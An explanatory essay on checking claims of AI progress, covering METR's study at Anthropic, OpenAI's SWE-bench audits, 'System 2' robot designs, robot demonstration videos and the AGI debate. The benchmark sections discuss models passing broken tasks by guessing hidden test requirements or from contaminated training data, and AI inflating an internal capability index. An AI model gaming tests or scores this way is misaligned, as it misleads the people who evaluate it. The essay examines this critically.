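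Models may also lack abilities that changing the scoring rule would not give them. Missing abilities explain the rejected research papers and useless evaluations better than weak tests do, because people judged that work directly and it still failed. But a newcomer's ignorance can look like poor judgment. An agent that doesn't know which experiments a team tried last year will propose some of them again. A tester could distinguish ignorance from poor judgment by giving the agent the team's notes and old discussions, and giving a capable human newcomer the same task without them. If the agent still chose poor questions and the newcomer chose good ones, the agent would lack more than context.

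Finally, a model can do its part well while something else limits the result. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Releasing software also involves deciding what to build, reviewing the code and dealing with users. If coding takes a share f of the time needed for a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, releases speed up by a factor of

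1 / ((1 − f) + f/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when f is about 0.36. So even if the AI's code were faultless, programmers spending a little over a third of their time on coding would explain the whole difference between 180% and 30%. The numbers would be the same if much of the extra code were bad and people threw it away. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations, but tracking individual changes from first draft to release would, because bad code would often be rejected, while good code would wait in the queue for review.

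The evidence from Anthropic points away from bottlenecks. METR spent 11 weeks studying AI's effect on research there, with access to confidential data. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that METR estimated the capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR also estimated that AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration, but called that share uncertain. It found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle that would slow progress over the next year, though it judged that AI couldn't yet make very significant contributions to the key stages of training entirely by itself. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

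METR measured the acceleration on Anthropic's internal capability index. If AI has become good at raising such scores, the index will rise faster even if the models aren't getting better at work that people have to judge. A better measure would be one the index doesn't include, such as how often researchers outside Anthropic choose to pursue a proposal without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it.

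## How can a laboratory's claim of progress be checked?

METR could estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving only because the company let it see confidential data for 11 weeks. Most people have to judge a claim of progress from what the laboratory chooses to publish, which is usually one of these:

- a score that the laboratory measured with its own harness
- a score that somebody else measured or reproduced
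- a demonstration, often a video
- a name for the system or one of its parts, such as "reasoning model" or "System 2"

A score can support a claim about how well a system did on particular tasks. A demonstration shows that the system did something at least once. The name a laboratory gives its system may describe how engineers built it, but it isn't evidence of ability.

A laboratory's own scores are hard to interpret when outsiders can't repeat the test. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* claims the best results on academic and internal benchmarks for a model that plans robots' actions. Outsiders can run only the academic ones. The same model averaged only 27% when Andon Labs had it deliver butter. The tasks were different, so both results can be right, but someone who had read only Google's announcement would probably have expected a higher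 score.

An independent test can show that a reported score is repeatable. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reproduced OpenAI's reported GPT-5.4 results on a coding benchmark to validate its own set-up. Independent scores still depend on the harness, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed, and on the quality of the tasks. The Center could have matched OpenAI's number exactly even if a third of the tasks were faulty.

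### Calling a program UNDERSTAND

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) objected to researchers giving parts of their programs misleading names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. Someone who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show, and may mislead many people, including himself. In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott suggests calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it performs part of understanding. Ireson-Paine, in a short account of the paper also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, notes that McDermott admitted to all three of the mistakes he ridiculed.

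McDermott's remedy of replacing a suggestive name with a meaningless one, such as G0034, works well on modern announcements. "Our reasoning model scores 90% on this test" becomes "G0034 scores 90% on this test", which keeps all the information about the score. But "You can trust it with contracts because it reasons" becomes "You can trust it with contracts because it's G0034", which gives no reason to trust it.

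The name "reasoning model" is still useful because users can tell from it that answers will take longer and cost more, but they can't tell when the extra text will help. In Anthropic's robot tests, changing the amount of reasoning mostly made no difference. Envisioning's *Wishful mnemonics* (2026) reports that McDermott's phrase has come back into use through Melanie Mitchell's writing on these models.

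Google has described similar functions of its robot models in two ways. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 "estimates its success and progress". Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Robotics ER 2* says that the later version, released on 30 July 2026 (*Gemini Robotics ER 2 explained*, 2026), "knows when a task is complete". The older wording is better because an estimate can be wrong. A tester could check either claim by showing the model finished and unfinished tasks and counting its mistakes. The test needs unfinished tasks because a model that always answered "complete" would be right about every finished one.

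Figure AI, a company that makes humanoid robots, writes that its software "is designed to reason like a human". This describes what the designers intended, so no test result could contradict it.

### What the robots' "System 2" does

Figure's software is also one of several robot systems with parts named after the psychologists' two kinds of thinking. Figure AI's *Helix* describes the first version, which controls a humanoid's upper body. "System 2" is an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, already trained on images and text from the internet. Seven to nine times a second, it turns a camera image, the positions of the robot's wrists and fingers, and a command into a list of numbers meant to summarize what the robot should do. "System 1", a much smaller network with 80 million parameters, combines the latest list with new camera images and sends movements 200 times a second,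 or about 25 times for each update from System 2.

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a similar arrangement and cites Kahneman as its inspiration. Its System 2 runs 10 times a second, and its System 1 produces movements at 120 a second. System 1 uses numbers from a middle layer of System 2's language model rather than its finished output, because NVIDIA's engineers found that this made the robot faster and more successful. This System 2 therefore doesn't write out a plan or any other text.

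Little of what Figure describes as Helix's System 2 would count as Type 2 processing under Evans and Stanovich's definition, which requires working memory and the ability to reason about imagined situations. Figure says System 2 works from the latest observation and the command, and mentions neither a memory of earlier steps nor a comparison of possible outcomes. The company trained System 1 and System 2 together to copy about 500 hours of movements by human operators. This training changed System 2 in whatever way helped System 1 copy better, which need not have involved deliberation. Figure's best example of Helix's intelligence is a robot that picks up a toy cactus when asked for "the desert item". That is impressive, but connecting a cactus with deserts looks more like quick association, which psychologists would assign to System 1.

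Google's system is closer to deliberation. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 can look up local recycling rules, decide which bin each object belongs in, and write an instruction for each step. A separate model carries out the instructions. Because they are in words, a tester can change one and see whether the robot's behaviour changes to match.

Cui, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *OpenHelix*, measured what a System 2 part contributes. They built a two-part system from openly available models and gave a simulated robot arm 1,000 sequences of five tasks. These are the average numbers of tasks it completed before failing:

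| | Standard instructions | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 alone | 3.27 | 1.42 |
| With System 2 | 3.30 | 1.72 |
| With System 2 and extra training | 3.45 | 2.26 |

System 2 made almost no difference with familiar wording but helped when the wording was new. The extra training required System 2 to predict the arm's movements, which made it attend more to the images. Even with this training, the results hardly changed when System 2 ran only once per task (3.44 and 2.20) instead of every ten steps.

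To find out why, Cui and colleagues looked at which words were closest to the numbers that an earlier version of System 2 passed on. They moved a block to the left during the task, but "right" stayed closer than "left" throughout. System 2 was mostly passing on the meaning of the instruction, though it made some use of the images, since the arm did much worse without them. The experiment used an older language model in simulation, so it doesn't show what the same part does in Figure's or NVIDIA's robots. Those companies could run the comparison by switching System 2 off, or by letting it look only once.

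The labels "System 1" and "System 2" can still be useful to engineers as memorable names for the two parts of a sensible design, which divides the work between a fast specialized part and a slow general one. The division helps because large models contain more knowledge but run slowly. Cui and colleagues note that one early robot model with 55 billion parameters made only one to three decisions a second, while small networks could make about 50.

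*From Machine Learning to Robotics* (2021) gives a better reason to take the analogy seriously. It suggests that a robot could work out a solution slowly and then train a fast network to imitate it, much as garage attendants practise parking until it takes no thought. This would be a real similarity to human learning, and testers could look for it by checking whether the robot relies less on the slow method as it practises.

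Even the engineering meaning of "dual system" varies. Cui and colleagues don't count GR00T N1 as one because, they say, its action part doesn't receive its own live camera images. Figure has since added a "System 0" for balance, which has no counterpart in Kahneman's theory.

### Two audits of coding benchmarks

Outsiders can check a public benchmark's tasks as well as the score. The best-documented checks are OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and its recommended replacement, SWE-bench Pro.

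Each SWE-bench task comes from a problem reported in open-source software that a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the old code, and passes if its fix satisfies tests it can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In the six months to February 2026, the best score on these tasks rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow improvement.

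For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. A second team checked any fault they found. They judged 59.4% of the tasks faulty:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. One test required a function with the name `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentioned.
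- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One task described a single fault, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%. If those tasks were impossible to pass honestly and every other task was sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, less than three percentage points above the best model's score.

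GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning showed knowledge of release notes describing a setting that the hidden tests required. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise over the previous six months.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, over up to 15 turns each, to see what they remembered. GPT-5 knew the answers, so a separate model checked that it hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced parts of some problems or solutions. This is good evidence of exposure in training, but OpenAI published examples rather than the share of tasks affected, and didn't measure how much exposure had raised the scores. OpenAI concluded that further gains no longer reflected meaningful improvement, which seems right for the last few points but doesn't imply that the earlier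 progress was memorization.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers per task reviewed the same 286 separately and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Notes from the Circus dates to 8 July 2026.

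A score of 80.3% means the best model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, but OpenAI found too few tasks with that fault (about 30 by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers') to account for all of them. The model must also have passed tasks with other faults, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or because the code was in its training data. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it.

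The audit also has weaknesses. Nobody describes a similar review of the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, which could contain more faults. The engineers saw only suspicious tasks, which may have made them quick to find fault. Mixing in some ordinary tasks would have shown how often they called a sound one broken. Still, OpenAI was criticizing a benchmark it had curated and another it had recommended, which makes the findings more believable than a company's complaint about a test it did badly on.

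An older way of testing avoids much of the contamination problem. The US standards agency NIST ran a secret test once a year for its speech recognition contests, according to Notes from the Circus. Participants had to return the data afterwards, so they couldn't study it. Keeping a test secret wouldn't prevent badly designed tasks, and it makes them harder for outsiders to find.

### What a robot video shows

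Robot videos raise three questions that a coding score doesn't: whether a person was controlling the robot, how many attempts the company filmed, and how much information the robot already had about the room.

Tesla's October 2024 event is the best-known example of remote control in a robot demonstration. Its Optimus robots walked among the guests and served drinks, and Elon Musk told the audience that "Optimus is not a canned video." That was true, but Understanding AI considers it fairly clear that people were controlling the robots remotely. The event was reasonable evidence that the hardware could do a bartender's job, but almost no evidence about the software. Seeing a robot in person doesn't rule out remote control, because the operator can be in another room.

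A rehearsed demonstration can mislead even when no operator is controlling the robot. In February 2026, robots from the Chinese company Unitree performed a martial arts routine with people at a televised gala. Nobody was steering the robots, but the routine was rehearsed, whereas a robot in a home has to cope with unexpected changes, such as a chair that wasn't there the day before.

Figure AI released a more informative video, *Introducing Helix 02*, on 27 January 2026. A humanoid robot unloads a dishwasher, puts the dishes in cabinets, loads the dishwasher again and starts it. The task takes about four minutes and 61 actions. When the robot's hands are full, it closes a drawer with its hip. Figure says that nobody controlled the robot or intervened, but doesn't say how many attempts it made.

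The number of attempts matters a great deal. If the robot succeeds at each action independently with probability p and can't recover from a mistake, it completes all 61 actions with probability p⁶¹. The last column gives the number of attempts a film crew would need for a 95% chance of at least one complete success.

| Success rate per action | Chance of completing all 61 | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
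| 95% | 4% | 67 |
| 99% | 54% | 4 |
| 99.9% | 94% | 2 |

Sixty-seven four-minute attempts would take about four and a half hours, plus the time to put the dishes back. With a long day of filming, a robot that fails 96% of the time could therefore produce the same video as one that fails 6% of the time. There is no sign that Figure did this, and the robot can apparently recover from some errors, which would raise its chances. But we can't tell from the video which robot we are watching. Even if Figure had filmed only one attempt, that single success would give a 95% interval for the robot's success rate of 21% to 100%.

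Figure's earlier announcement has a similar gap. It reports that robots with the first Helix handled "thousands of novel items" in systematic tests that excluded everything used in training. Excluding those items was good practice, but the announcement doesn't give the number of failures, so the success rate could be 99% or 30%.

Companies could answer most of these doubts with little effort by publishing every attempt from a session, letting a visitor rearrange the kitchen, and having the visitor switch off the robot's wireless connection. The last check should be easy for Figure, because it says its software runs on the robot.

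### Has artificial general intelligence arrived?

Some claims of progress concern AI as a whole. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026) that current language models are already artificial general intelligence (AGI) by reasonable standards.

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of artificial general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Johnson, who described the essay for the University of California, they look for breadth across subjects and depth within them, but don't require perfection, mastery of everything, or a mind that works like ours. They sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment, people took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The next is expert work, such as gold-medal performance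 at olympiads. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve. They think the best models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on weaker evidence.

They reply to objections mainly by asking whether we would apply the same standard to a person. They point out that people have false memories, much as models make things up. They also argue that a model can be intelligent without a body, since we would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't reduce his intelligence.

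In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the definition of AGI, which originally meant flexible, reliable competence in many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They argue that benchmarks provide little evidence of this competence, because developers train for them and models can do much worse when conditions change slightly. They also point to small economic effects, citing an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

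They mainly argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Pigeons have learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason flexibly. In a study of news sources, language models' verdicts often matched people's but were based on different criteria. The models stayed confident even when the evidence was thin enough that people tended to withhold judgement.

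The news study is the strongest evidence in the reply, and it is a study of behaviour. It shows that wider testing can reveal differences that matching answers hide, which weakens the claim that we can't learn about the process from behaviour. The economic evidence is less persuasive because productivity also depends on how quickly companies adopt a tool, and some of the cited automation research dates from 2023.

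Philosophers found other weaknesses in the original essay. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story notes that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, then dismiss physical skills as a human-centred requirement. Tim Maudlin objects to treating people and machines alike, because when a person answers well, we already know a lot about how people produce answers, and it is rational to use that knowledge. This seems right, and it applies to test scores too, since passing an exam is weaker evidence of a model's related abilities than of a person's.

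Much of the dispute is about the definition of AGI. If AGI means doing almost all cognitive tasks that can be done through a keyboard, the case for it is fairly good. If it means coping reliably with unfamiliar environments, including physical ones, robots that can't load a washing machine count against it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post, concludes that the question Chen and colleagues ask is a bigger problem than their argument. More benchmark results won't end the dispute unless each side says which result would change its mind.

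### Seven questions for any claim

Asking for such a result is useful with narrower claims as well. Bean and colleagues' recommendations are for people who design benchmarks, but someone reading an announcement can get a long way with seven questions. Here they are with the answers for Helix 02:

| Question | Helix 02, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| What ability is the claim about, and how does the company define it? | Moving and handling objects as one continuous behaviour, which is fairly clear. Figure also says that System 2 "reasons slowly about goals", but doesn't define reasoning. |
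| Were the tasks new to the system? | Not stated. The robot may have trained in this kitchen with these dishes. |
| What harness or other help did it have? | Onboard sensors and no human intervention. Figure doesn't list the instructions the robot received. |
| How many trials were there, and how many failed? | One success on video, with no other figures. |
| How well do people do under the same conditions? | Not stated. The robot averaged about four seconds per action. |
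| Who ran the test and chose what to publish? | Figure did both. |
| What result would have counted against the claim? | Not stated. |

*US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) attributes the details to the company, and The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* also relies on Figure's account. Neither article shows that anyone outside the company ran the test.

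If we accept Figure's word that nobody was controlling the robot, the announcement supports the claim that one humanoid completed a long and varied household job at least once. That is an achievement, especially since the models in Artificial Analysis's simulated test placed only five dishes in 90 attempts. The announcement doesn't show that the robot can do the job reliably or in other kitchens.

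Twenty consecutive runs in a kitchen that Figure hadn't seen would take less than an hour and a half, not counting the time to reset the dishes. Nineteen successes would give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of 76% to 99%. Figure could also announce beforehand that fewer than, say, 15 successes would mean the robot wasn't ready for customers' homes.
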